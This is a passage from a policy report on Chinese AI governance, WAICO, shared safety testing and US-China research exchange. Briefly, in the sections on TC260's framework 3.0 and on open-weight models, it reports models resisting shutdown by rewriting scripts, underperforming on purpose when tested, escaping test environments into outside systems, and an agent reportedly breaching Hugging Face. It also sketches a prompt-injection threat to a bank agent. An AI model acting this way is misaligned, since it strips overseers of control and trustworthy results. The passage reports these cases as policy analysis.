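Weak capacity can also be dangerous in the narrower sense that AI safety specialists use, as in countries where nobody checks orders for synthetic DNA. A pathogen released there would spread to other countries. That gives those countries a good reason to pay for better checks, but a much weaker reason to pay for AI in manufacturing or the arts.

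### Demand from developing countries

The best evidence that governments want help with capacity-building comes from the UN, which received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A Chinese diplomat who wants many governments to sign a text therefore has a reason to start with capacity-building, whatever Beijing thinks about the risks.

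Leaders made similar requests in Shanghai. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, called for wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to a summary from Caixin Global. Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, told Profit.kz (2026) that countries now compete for talent, computing power, data and a chance to shape international rules. Guests at a Chinese conference have reason to be polite about Chinese projects, so their speeches are weaker evidence than the UN consultation.

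The United States announced Kazakhstan as a new partner in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, three weeks before Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan's government seems to want help from both sides, which suggests that the demand for help is genuine and that joining WAICO does not mean choosing China over the United States.

Some countries also want help with security. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, asked for AI to be used against online fraud and human trafficking, and welcomed China's participation in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence across borders. Thailand is not on SESEC's list of WAICO members. Fraud is a very different problem from loss of control, but officials who exchange warnings about scams could later use the same contacts to report dangerous failures of AI systems.

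### Markets and influence

Chinese companies could also gain customers from capacity-building. Yao et al. praise Malaysia for building what they call a "sovereign" AI ecosystem, in which the company Skyvast Cloud runs infrastructure on Chinese AI chips and DeepSeek's open models. A national platform uses Z.AI models that Malaysians have adapted. Malaysia controls its data and can keep running models it has downloaded even if the developers change their plans. But it would still depend on a foreign supplier for new chips, which is close to the technological dependency that Yao et al. also warn against.

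WAICO could help this business grow, because a platform that matches supply with demand would connect Chinese suppliers with foreign ministries and companies. According to Magliveras, the agreement also lets WAICO earn money from "cooperative projects" and accept contributions from companies, if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. A Chinese cloud provider could presumably sponsor a training course on its own products. Such a course might be useful, but it would probably teach students little about the products' flaws.

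None of this shows that sales are the main motive. DeepSeek's models are free to download, and governments often promote their companies' exports alongside goals they sincerely hold.

Influence probably matters more. DigiChina describes the July 2026 conference as a crucial place for Beijing to pitch a different model of global AI development, at a time of growing tension with the United States. WAICO's purpose of a "non-discriminatory environment" resembles Chinese objections to US export controls, and every member accepts that wording when it signs. Magliveras thinks WAICO's promoters mainly want to attract Asian and African states, which carry great weight in the UN General Assembly. He argues that if WAICO produced binding rules, the UN could hardly leave them out of its own discussions. SESEC points out that most members have limited technological capabilities and leaves open whether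 they will adopt Chinese-led standards.

The United States also uses development to attract partners. At the second Pax Silica summit in June 2026, it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership, which Brookings describes as taking a pro-growth approach to AI.

Demand and diplomacy seem to explain this emphasis better than the claim that unequal access is a major safety risk. Xiao Qian dropped capacity-building and the digital divide from her 2026 lists for talks between China and the United States, while Chinese officials continued to stress them in texts for a worldwide audience. If Chinese experts saw unequal access as one of the main dangers of AI, it would be odd to leave it out of talks with the country that has the most computing power. The pattern isn't perfect, since Sun Chenghao kept access to digital infrastructure on his list.

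### Does development crowd out safety?

Officials have limited time and money, so a summit that focuses on data centres and farming leaves less of both for dangerous models. The Chinese texts give this worry some support, since safety takes up about a tenth of the Action Plan and a phrase in the AI+ Initiative, and WAICO has no clear safety function. Development can also add to the risk, because wider access to capable open-weight models lets more people misuse them.

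Yao et al. reply that Western governments have also moved away from safety, citing the summits in Paris and India and the new names of the British and American safety institutes. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames only China, but it suggests that the shift is happening in several places, which does not make it less of a problem.

A better answer is that development brings in countries that safety meetings left out. Of the 37 WAICO members that SESEC lists, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. The other 33 include Pakistan, Ethiopia and Vietnam, which together have about 450 million people. Only Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai, "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*,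 a Xinhua report carried by the Kenyan broadcaster KBC.

Most of these countries have no company near the frontier, so their membership would do little to make the next frontier model safer. They could still report failures, test models in their own languages and limit the damage from an attack. But joining an organisation that matches buyers with sellers does not by itself lead a country to do any of this. The reply will be convincing if WAICO's first training courses and working groups include safety testing; otherwise the critics will have a strong case.

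Safety and development do not have to compete, and many Western and UN texts already combine them. The Bletchley Declaration and both of the General Assembly's 2024 resolutions on AI mention both safe AI and support for developing countries. The G20's AI for Africa's Development initiative, from South Africa's 2025 presidency, includes plans for five AI innovation centres across the continent. More than twenty countries, including China, have joined a UN network for AI capacity-building, and the UN plans to propose a fund, according to Caixin Global. In his Shanghai speech, Guterres asked for affordable computing and more training, as well as governance standards on model testing that countries would mutually recognise.

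## What do the Chinese proposals want from common standards and shared testing?

The Chinese government had already asked for something close to the mutually recognised testing standards that Guterres wanted. In Article 8, the 2025 Action Plan called for more dialogue between national standards bodies and backed three international ones: ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU. It also called for industry to help draft standards and for countries to work faster on technical standards for safety, industry and ethics.

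At ISO and the IEC, experts nominated by national standards bodies draft a standard together, and the member bodies then vote on it. The standard is voluntary, but companies can hardly avoid it once a law, a government purchaser or a large customer requires it.

Article 8 does not specify what a safety standard would contain. It could be a rule on keeping records or a test of whether an AI agent resists being switched off, and countries would agree much more easily on the record-keeping rule. Sam Daws of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sees "a high degree of similarity" between EU, US and Chinese legislation on system testing, safe deployment and performance monitoring, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). But countries with similar laws can still run very different tests.

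### A model tested in Shanghai and deployed in Jakarta

Suppose a bank in Jakarta wants to use an AI agent built on a Chinese model to answer customers' questions and move money between their accounts. A laboratory in Shanghai has already tested the agent, and Indonesia's regulator would like to rely on that result instead of repeating the test. China and Indonesia would first have to agree on four things.

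1. **The threat.** The regulators decide what the test is for. Here, a thief might hide instructions in a document so that the agent sends him another customer's money.
2. **The test set.** They choose the attacks, perhaps 500 of them, in Indonesian as well as Chinese and English. They keep some of the attacks secret.
3. **The pass mark.** They decide how many attacks may succeed and how often the tester tries each one. An attack that works once in 100 tries will usually fail in a single trial, but a thief who repeats it 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of success.
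4. **The tester.** Somebody has to confirm that the Shanghai laboratory is competent and independent of the developer. The Chinese and Indonesian accreditation bodies already belong to an international arrangement for accepting each other's laboratories in many ordinary fields. For AI safety, they would need to agree on what a competent laboratory looks like.

The laboratory then issues a report on a specific version of the agent, the Indonesian regulator accepts the report, and the bank switches the agent on.

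The arrangement could soon fail if the developer updates the model, because the report would then cover a version the bank no longer uses. The bank might also give the agent access to a payment system that the laboratory never tested. The two regulators would therefore need a rule on which changes require a new test.

A harder problem arises if one country's safety test includes political content. TC260, the Chinese standards committee responsible for most AI safety standards, issued requirements for generative AI services in 2024 that list 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". A test might have 400 questions on political content and 200 on fraud and weapons, with a pass mark of 95 per cent. A model that got 18 questions wrong would pass with 97 per cent. If all 18 were about fraud and weapons, the model would have given dangerous help on 9 per cent of those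 questions, but a regulator in Jakarta who saw only the overall result would not know.

Conversely, a model that never helps with weapons could fail in Shanghai because it answers questions about Chinese history too freely. Indonesia restricts other content, such as blasphemy, so neither country would want the other's content test. The simplest solution is for the laboratory to report a separate score for each threat and for Indonesia to recognise only the scores it needs.

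Recent Chinese results suggest that testing for harmful content would be a poor way to judge the safety of the bank's agent. In early 2026, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tested agents that run on users' own devices. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the agents rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. A bank would care much more about the failure to refuse such tasks.

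CAICT had also widened its tests that February, after narrowing them in 2025. Its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 covers agents, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. This makes CAICT a more plausible partner for the kind of tests Western institutes run. However, Concordia AI noted that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark.

### Which Chinese standards could others recognise?

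TC260, or National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Its documents and a model from Shanghai AI Laboratory differ in what another country could do with them.

| Document | Date | Subject | Possible use abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Types of risk and measures against them | Shared categories and risk levels |
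| Emergency response guidelines | September 2025 | Classifying, grading and handling AI incidents | A common scale for alerts |
| Safety Capability Maturity Model | July 2026 | How well an organisation manages AI safety | Ratings of developers |
| Agent identity standard (GB/Z 185-2026) | 2026 | Identification of AI agents | Identity records that work across borders |

The best-known proposal is TC260's framework, first released as version 1.0 on 9 September 2024. Its name has been translated in two ways because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) used "safety", while Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) used "security". The committee wrote it to carry out Xi's 2023 Initiative and to build consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and researchers. One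 of the framework's principles was openness to cooperation.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* says Version 1.0 had "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". The drafters warned, for example, that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Chinese officials had therefore put these dangers in writing ten months before the Action Plan, which left them out.

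TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. The new version refined the types of risk and introduced principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Grading matters for mutual recognition because two regulators cannot apply the same pass mark until they agree on how dangerous a use is. The committee also warned that criminals could use open-source models to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered the warning significant but the remedy unsatisfying, because TC260 recommended only a stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from those models.

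### What is new in version 3.0?

TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's National Cybersecurity Week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The document contains the full Chinese text followed by an English translation, so a foreign regulator can check one against the other. The same kind of check was useful with CnAISDA's Initiative.

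TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more specific about misbehaving models than the government's Action Plan. It describes reported cases in which models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, or did worse on purpose when they detected a test. In other cases, models broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores, which sounds like the Hugging Face incident. TC260 also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and may develop in ways that people cannot predict or control.

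TC260 wants countries to align their AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and it names WAICO as a platform for doing so. It also proposes research into agreed norms for catastrophic AI risks, and closer international consensus on preventing loss of control, particularly of agents. WAICO's functions already include coordinating technical standards, so the standards committee and WAICO's founders both seem to want that coordination to happen through WAICO.

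The text also helps explain Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks", which Rebecca Arcesati had noted in his July speech. In TC260's scheme, inherent risks are flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing systems. Secondary risks are effects on society, culture and the environment, and include the possibility that AI escapes human control. This supports Arcesati's suggestion that Xi was referring partly to flaws in the models themselves. But TC260 also counts badly labelled training data as an inherent risk, so the phrase is weak evidence of how seriously Xi takes alignment.

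TC260 also lists foreign export controls as an inherent safety risk, because they could cut off supplies of chips, software and services. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, calls this the most notable clause in the document. US officials could not easily endorse it. The commentary adds that TC260 lists illegal content that threatens the state's ideology as a risk, and that its principles for trustworthy AI include a right not to be forced to take sides.

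A foreign government could adopt the appendix on agents without accepting any of this. According to OhmyNews, TC260 recommends giving each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible. It also recommends that a person approve high-risk actions and that operators cancel an agent's credentials when they retire it. The bank in Jakarta, for example, could require an employee to approve every large transfer.

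The framework is not law. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law compared it to a ruler that regulators can measure companies against. He also thought following it could earn a company more trust from its customers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the internet regulator to keep its influence without rushing out new binding rules.

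The framework describes risks and precautions in general terms, which limits what "recognising" it could mean. Indonesia could borrow its categories, but could not accept a certificate of compliance as it would a test result, because the tests and pass marks have to come from the standards that TC260 writes under the framework.

### The working group that writes the standards

Since March 2026, TC260 has had a working group, WG9, solely for AI safety. Most of this work previously fell to a group that also dealt with quantum computing and other new technologies. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs WG9. His four deputies come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a state centre that evaluates the security of information technology.

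At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called on the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. This is the clearest sign that Chinese standard-setters, as well as diplomats, are interested in mutual recognition. It also makes Zhou an obvious person for a foreign institute to approach, because his laboratory runs frontier tests and his working group can turn a test into a national standard. But foreign partners may be reluctant to send details of dangerous capabilities to a group whose leaders include a police institute.

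TC260's priorities for 2026, published four days later, do not include mutual recognition. Concordia AI lists six: grading AI applications, the maturity of organisations' security capabilities, human-like chatbots, agents, guardrails, and data protection. The grading and agent standards would help most in the Jakarta example.

WG9 also has to propose a structured system of standards. TC260's first version of this system, from January 2025, listed the standards it planned to write to implement version 1.0 of the framework. By spring 2026 the committee had not updated the list for version 2.0, and version 3.0 has since added more for the group to cover. A foreign institute that wants to influence the tests would do best to contact WG9 before the group finishes the drafts.

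### Emergencies and maturity

TC260's emergency response guidelines, released on 22 September 2025, could be useful sooner. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes them as a framework for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. If Chinese and American officials use the contact points that Xiao Qian proposed, they will need to know whether they mean the same thing by a "serious" incident. They could begin by comparing the Chinese scale with an American one.

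The guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks, and a scale that counts only disruption and financial loss could rank those risks too low. For example, an agent that copies itself onto outside servers might cause no damage for weeks, so it would rank below a chatbot that is offline for an afternoon.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the next step after an incident line would be to define shared protocols for critical threats, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. He named uncontrollable agents, and cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors. Such a protocol would in effect be a common standard, and two governments could write it much faster than ISO's members could.

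The Safety Capability Maturity Model, which Shanghai AI Laboratory presented at CnAISDA's July workshop, would serve a different purpose, since maturity models usually rate how well an organisation manages something, in steps from improvised to measured and steadily improving. China already has a five-level national maturity model for data security. The laboratory's model has a good chance of becoming the basis of a national standard, because TC260 listed maturity assessment as a priority in April and Zhou leads both the laboratory and WG9.

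The Indonesian regulator could infer from a high rating that the developer probably keeps records, handles complaints and repairs faults, which a single test of a model cannot show. A well-organised company can still release a dangerous model, so the rating could supplement the laboratory's test in Shanghai but not replace it. Ratings would be easier to share than test questions because they reveal nothing about how to misuse a model.

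### What do the AI safety institutes test together?

The international network of AI safety institutes has more practical experience of shared testing than any Chinese body. Its members have run joint tests since November 2024, mainly to find out why different teams get different results. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

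The US, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise on Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from the American company Meta. In the second, a larger group tested models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Malay and Swahili. In the third, which they reported in July 2025, the institutes tested agents, looking at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Leaks and fraud are the main worries of a bank like the one in Jakarta.

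None of the participants named in these three exercises was Chinese, although the network tested models in Mandarin. China was absent because it is not a member of the network, so its absence does not mean that its institutions declined to take part. The organisers of CnAISDA's July 2026 workshop did not announce a joint test.

Joint testing is less ambitious than mutual recognition. The institutes did not set a pass mark, and no regulator had to accept the results. But the institutes did work on problems from the second and third steps of the Jakarta example, such as how to translate a test without making it easier and how to decide whether an answer counts as harmful. A Chinese team could repeat the first exercise on its own and compare its scores with the published ones.

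So far, Chinese and Western testers have got no further than agreeing on what to study. In the 2026 Singapore text, to which staff of CAICT and Alibaba contributed, Casper and Mindermann give separate sections to loss-of-control risk assessment and to secure infrastructure for evaluations. Such infrastructure could, for example, let a tester examine a model without being able to copy it.

Regional groups might move first. South Korea's AI safety institute has been preparing principles with Singapore for managing the risks of AI agents, according to OhmyNews, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has its own AI safety network. If Singapore tested a Chinese agent for its neighbours, Indonesia could recognise the result from a fellow ASEAN member without having to decide whether to trust a Chinese laboratory. But Chinese testers would learn little from the test unless they took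 part.

### Safety knowledge or market power?

A standard is an easy way to pass on what testers have learned. The advice on agents in version 3.0 would help the Indonesian bank even if it chose an American model, and TC260 publishes it free in English. On this reading, Article 8 and the platforms in Article 12 are mainly a way to share safety knowledge, and their commercial effects are secondary.

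The other reading is that China wants to shape markets and rules. A company whose methods become the standard doesn't have to change its products, while its competitors may have to redesign theirs. International standards are voluntary, but they still carry legal weight because World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base their technical regulations on them.

China's industry ministry (MIIT) set targets in its *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) of more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026, and Chinese participation in writing more than 20 international ones. The ministry wrote the guidelines with the internet regulator and other departments, for an industry it wants to grow. They are evidence of commercial motives, though Western companies send engineers to ISO committees for much the same reasons.

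The South Korean outlet OhmyNews warns that South Korea could have to adopt other countries' standards for agents and robots if it does not write its own soon. Chinese commentators worry that other countries will write rules to keep Chinese products out. *What can China-US cooperation contribute to the exploration of AI governance*, published in the state newspaper Global Times, supports regional cooperation on AI rules to reduce compliance costs, but cautions that overly strict rules could create "unnecessary market barriers". The newspaper presumably understands that Chinese rules can also act as trade barriers.

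The balance between the two motives probably depends on the standard. Advice to have a person approve large payments is almost entirely about sharing knowledge, since no supplier gains much from it. A format for agents' identity records has more to do with market power. If Indonesia required the format in GB/Z 185-2026, Chinese suppliers could sell their agents there without changes, while American suppliers would have to adapt theirs. The format could still make Indonesians safer by helping investigators find out whose agent had taken someone's money.

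Whether China accepts other countries' tests would be the best evidence of what Beijing wants. If Beijing mainly wants to share knowledge, Chinese regulators should be willing to accept a Singaporean test of a foreign model for use in China. Zhou's call for mutual recognition implies such acceptance, but the Action Plan puts its platforms in an article about helping developing countries, where China would more naturally supply tests than accept them.

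Before Indonesia recognises a Chinese standard, it can check whether a laboratory in Jakarta can repeat the standard's test and whether a model from another country can pass it.

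## On what conditions would each side share safety research?

A laboratory in Jakarta can repeat a Chinese safety test only if the Chinese testers share enough of their method. Western and Chinese experts have described when they would share such work with a rival. Their conditions would allow a good deal of published research to be shared, but very little that is secret.

### The usual Western test

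Most Western authors who favour cooperation say a country should share work that makes AI safer, as long as sharing it does little to make a rival's systems more capable and exposes no secrets. Such secrets might include a company's training methods or what an intelligence agency knows about weak points in foreign networks.

Every Chinese list includes "evaluation methods", a term that covers material of very different sensitivity. Suppose American and Chinese testers want to know whether a model can help a beginner with dangerous laboratory work. The table gives rough ratings for what they might share, with interpretability research included for comparison.

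| Material | Makes AI safer? | Makes a rival's models more capable? | Exposes secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and scoring rules of the test | Yes | Hardly | No |
| The test questions | Yes, among trusted testers | Slightly, if developers train on them | Yes, and some are hazardous |
| Techniques for getting a model's best performance | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Results for an unreleased model | Yes | No | Yes |
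| Interpretability method shown on an open-weight model | Probably | Possibly | No |
| Interpretability findings on a closed model | Probably | Possibly | Yes |

American agencies already separate secret tests from safeguards they can share. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret environment, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The agency and Anthropic also built classifiers to guard against nuclear misuse, and other developers can learn the method through the Frontier Model Forum. An arrangement with China would be far harder to negotiate, but it could likewise keep tests secret while sharing safeguards.

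The United States has limited what it can share about cyberattacks. A June 2026 executive order set up a benchmark to decide which models need government scrutiny, and the benchmark is classified because its thresholds could reveal how American agencies attack and defend networks. US officials could tell their Chinese counterparts how they organise such testing, but not what score would lead to scrutiny.

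Interpretability research suits open publication better than test questions do. Suppose researchers find a signal inside Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model that appears when the model gives a false answer despite having learned information that contradicts it. They can publish the finding without exposing anyone's secrets, and other developers can look for a similar signal. But the research can also boost capabilities, as Guest and Williams noted, and someone could use the same technique to find and suppress whatever makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Researchers already publish a lot of this work, though, so holding back an ordinary paper would protect little.

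### What Cai Cuihong and Xiao Qian ask for

Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises three principles that Cai Cuihong, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, set out in May 2026. The first is reciprocity, under which both countries would exchange information on incidents, evaluation methods, red-teaming, deepfake detection and the origin of content. China would not accept "being folded passively into risk-assessment, technology-review or compliance frameworks" that the United States alone had defined.

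Her second principle, bounded scope, would limit the talks to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control and AI in nuclear command. Cai does not want governments to use AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of talent. Her third principle, openness, means that AI governance must include the Global South and not be limited to a few technological powers.

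Xiao Qian of CISS is more concerned with the circumstances of the talks. In her September article, she asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, and to stop presenting every AI development as part of a strategic rivalry. She also wanted safe venues, either online or in third countries, where experts could discuss technical matters frankly without worrying that it would make it harder for them to travel or cause trouble for their employers.

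### Can both sets of conditions be met?

The two sides could share research reciprocally and still meet the Western criterion for sharing if they began with published tests and open-weight models, as Xiao's joint working group could. If they chose the tests together, neither would have to accept the other's framework.

Finding two institutions that can make the exchange is harder, because of the gap between expertise and authority that Xiao described. According to Asia Society, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most testing expertise in the American government, but it relies on voluntary agreements with companies and cannot block a release. The White House pushed out CAISI's new director after four days in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its evaluation reports. A Chinese laboratory that sent CAISI its methods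 that summer might have received little in return. China has no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks, so American officials also lack a clear counterpart.

The two sides are closest on limiting the scope of cooperation, because American negotiators also want a narrow agenda. Asia Society thinks nuclear and biological risks may be easier to discuss than cyberattacks, partly because Washington accuses China of cyber operations against American infrastructure. But Cai also wants to protect open-source models and cloud services from security restrictions, which conflicts with both governments' current policies.

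President Trump said in Shenzhen on 19 November that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That makes a worldwide agreement unlikely soon. The two countries could still openly publish what they learn, and a test published in Chinese and English would be available to Indonesia the same day. Cai's principle can therefore apply to methods, but hardly to the secret parts of a test.

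Xiao's condition about venues is the easiest to meet, since Chinese and Western scientists already meet in places such as Singapore. Protecting the participants is harder, because conference organisers don't control visas, security investigations or employers. The two governments could promise not to hold attendance at a particular meeting against anyone. Participants would have trouble checking whether officials had kept the promise, but even a weak promise might persuade cautious universities to let their staff attend.

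### The Entity List and distillation

The US Entity List names foreign organisations that need special permission to receive controlled American goods, software and technology. The US Commerce Department added Zhipu AI, now Z.AI, in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a founding member of CnAISDA, in March. The rules generally do not cover published research, so an American scientist can discuss a published paper with either organisation. Sending unpublished testing software might require a licence, and most university researchers would have to ask a lawyer to find out.

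The restrictions can also change quickly. In September 2025, the department extended them to companies at least half-owned by listed organisations, according to the trade scholar Cui in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. Washington suspended the extension that November under a trade truce. Alvin Wang Graylin writes in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that export controls and Entity List designations have since become the main grievance, ahead of tariffs.

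According to Asia Society, the US government also used export rules in mid-2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, because foreign adversaries might bypass its safeguards. While such an order is in force, a Chinese team cannot repeat an American test on the model.

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, has made matters worse. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Anthropic warned in May 2026 that large-scale distillation, export-control loopholes and access to computing power abroad could bring Chinese laboratories within a few months of American ones. After China's Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, people in Washington argued about whether Chinese firms had used distillation to copy capabilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double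 standards.

Some American analysts want to punish distillation with Entity List designations and sanctions. An article in Lawfare argues that tighter export controls would backfire, because companies short of resources depend more on the Chinese government and so have more reason to follow its priorities.

A Chinese safety team testing an American model can easily look like a company distilling it, because both send tens of thousands of questions and keep the answers. The American developer could avoid this problem by running the team's test itself and sharing only the scores, but the team could not then check whether the developer had marked the answers correctly.

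### The dispute over open-weight models

The two sides disagree more sharply about open-weight models than about anything else on the Chinese lists, because these models are the easiest for rivals to study together and the hardest to keep from anyone who would misuse them.

In Article 5 of the 2025 Action Plan, the Chinese government calls for safety guidelines and open-source communities that work across borders, but it limits the open flow of technology to resources that are not sensitive. The plan does not specify who decides what is sensitive.

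In Paris in February 2025, Fu Ying disagreed with Yoshua Bengio about open source. She argued that it gives people a better chance of finding and fixing problems, and that the secrecy of the large American companies makes people nervous. Bengio worried that criminals could misuse open models, though he accepted that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek than in ChatGPT. Both were right, because anyone can download an open model, including researchers and criminals. Fu's argument is weaker when it comes to fixing problems, because the developer cannot recall a faulty model after people have downloaded it.

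Xiao gives a newer example that supports Fu's position, in which an open-source model from Z.AI helped contain the OpenAI agent that reportedly got into Hugging Face's systems. Defenders anywhere can run such a model without asking its developer, which matters in an emergency. On the American side, Bessent said in November that keeping a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

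Chinese companies also have commercial reasons for openness. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* mentions goodwill, investment, talent and possible customers for Chinese cloud services, and adds that companies short of chips struggle to serve many users themselves while training their next models. A proposal to end open releases would therefore threaten their business as well as a diplomatic position. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may sort the models into risk tiers instead.

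### What do China's export controls cover?

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft was open for comment until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering immediately. The table follows *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the law firm Akin, and Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*.

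| Treatment | AI technology |
|---|---|
| Export prohibited | Some systems for verifying suspected deepfakes in data that cross China's border; AI for advanced cyberattacks; models trained on China's "core data"; high-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure and core government work |
| Licence required | The largest or leading models; models trained on "important data"; accurate deepfake detectors; tools that discover software flaws; frontier agents; chip designs; computing clusters; some speech and translation systems |

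In Colville's reading, a model needs a licence if it has at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or ranks in the top ten on a leaderboard. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports instead that the size threshold applies to models that were also trained on important data. On 20 November, Akin still described the scope of the technologies as unsettled.

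The draft would still allow open releases. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, and the ministries promise simpler procedures for open-source exports, including automatic licences. Officials normally approve any complete application for an automatic licence. Colville, now at the Australian think tank ASPI, thinks the main question is whether this will be extra paperwork or a new means of control. Concordia AI told readers of AI Safety in China that the controls were not the end of open weights.

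According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), foreign customers can still use a Chinese model through an application programming interface (API), which sends their questions to the developer's system. Putting a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export. This distinction makes sense for safety because a developer can cut off a dangerous user of its API. The same reasoning counts against automatic licences for open-source exports.

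A ministry spokesperson said the controls were for safety, including preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. The ministry also called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no earlier revision with an interim registration system, and describes the list as a way to use other countries' dependence on Chinese technology. Both motives are plausible, since the ban on attack tools clearly concerns misuse, but the list also covers chip designs and translation systems, which have little to do with loss of control.

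That ban also covers AI that is good at escaping test environments and copying itself, according to Colville. The draft is much weaker than the red line on self-copying that scientists agreed on in Beijing in 2024, because a company could still build such a system and use it in China.

The controls could also hinder research that Chinese experts want to share. Cai includes deepfake detection in her reciprocal exchange, but the draft would require a licence for detectors with at least 98 per cent accuracy and recall (the share of fakes they catch). A Chinese laboratory sending an unpublished detector to a partner in Singapore might already have to register it. If the laboratory published the detector first, the exemption for public technology would presumably apply. Chinese and American export rules thus both favour published research and make it hardest to share the private test material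 for which researchers most need a trusted partner.

### The official dialogue in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue in Beijing in May. The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed it on 19 May, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The first round took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the dialogue, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

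Putting AI safety in a trade channel gives it powerful sponsors, but it also means safety tests are negotiated alongside tariffs and chips. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the American side wanted to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese side wanted the United States to lift export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie says the Americans brought technical experts, whereas Asia Society says the talks badly lacked technical expertise. Trading chips for safety commitments would fail the usual Western test, because more chips would directly make Chinese models more capable.

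The leaders met again in Washington on 25 September and agreed on the channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It also said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Trump uses the term for AI in general, not just for machines that surpass humans at everything, because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Chinese sources still call the talks the China–US AI dialogue (中美人工智能对话).

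Neither government has kept the calm that Xiao asked for.

| Date in 2026 | Talks | New restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| September | First round; agreement on the incident channel | |
| 16 October | | China proposes export controls and starts registration |
| By 20 October | | US tells civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI and sanctions companies over alleged theft of trade secrets |
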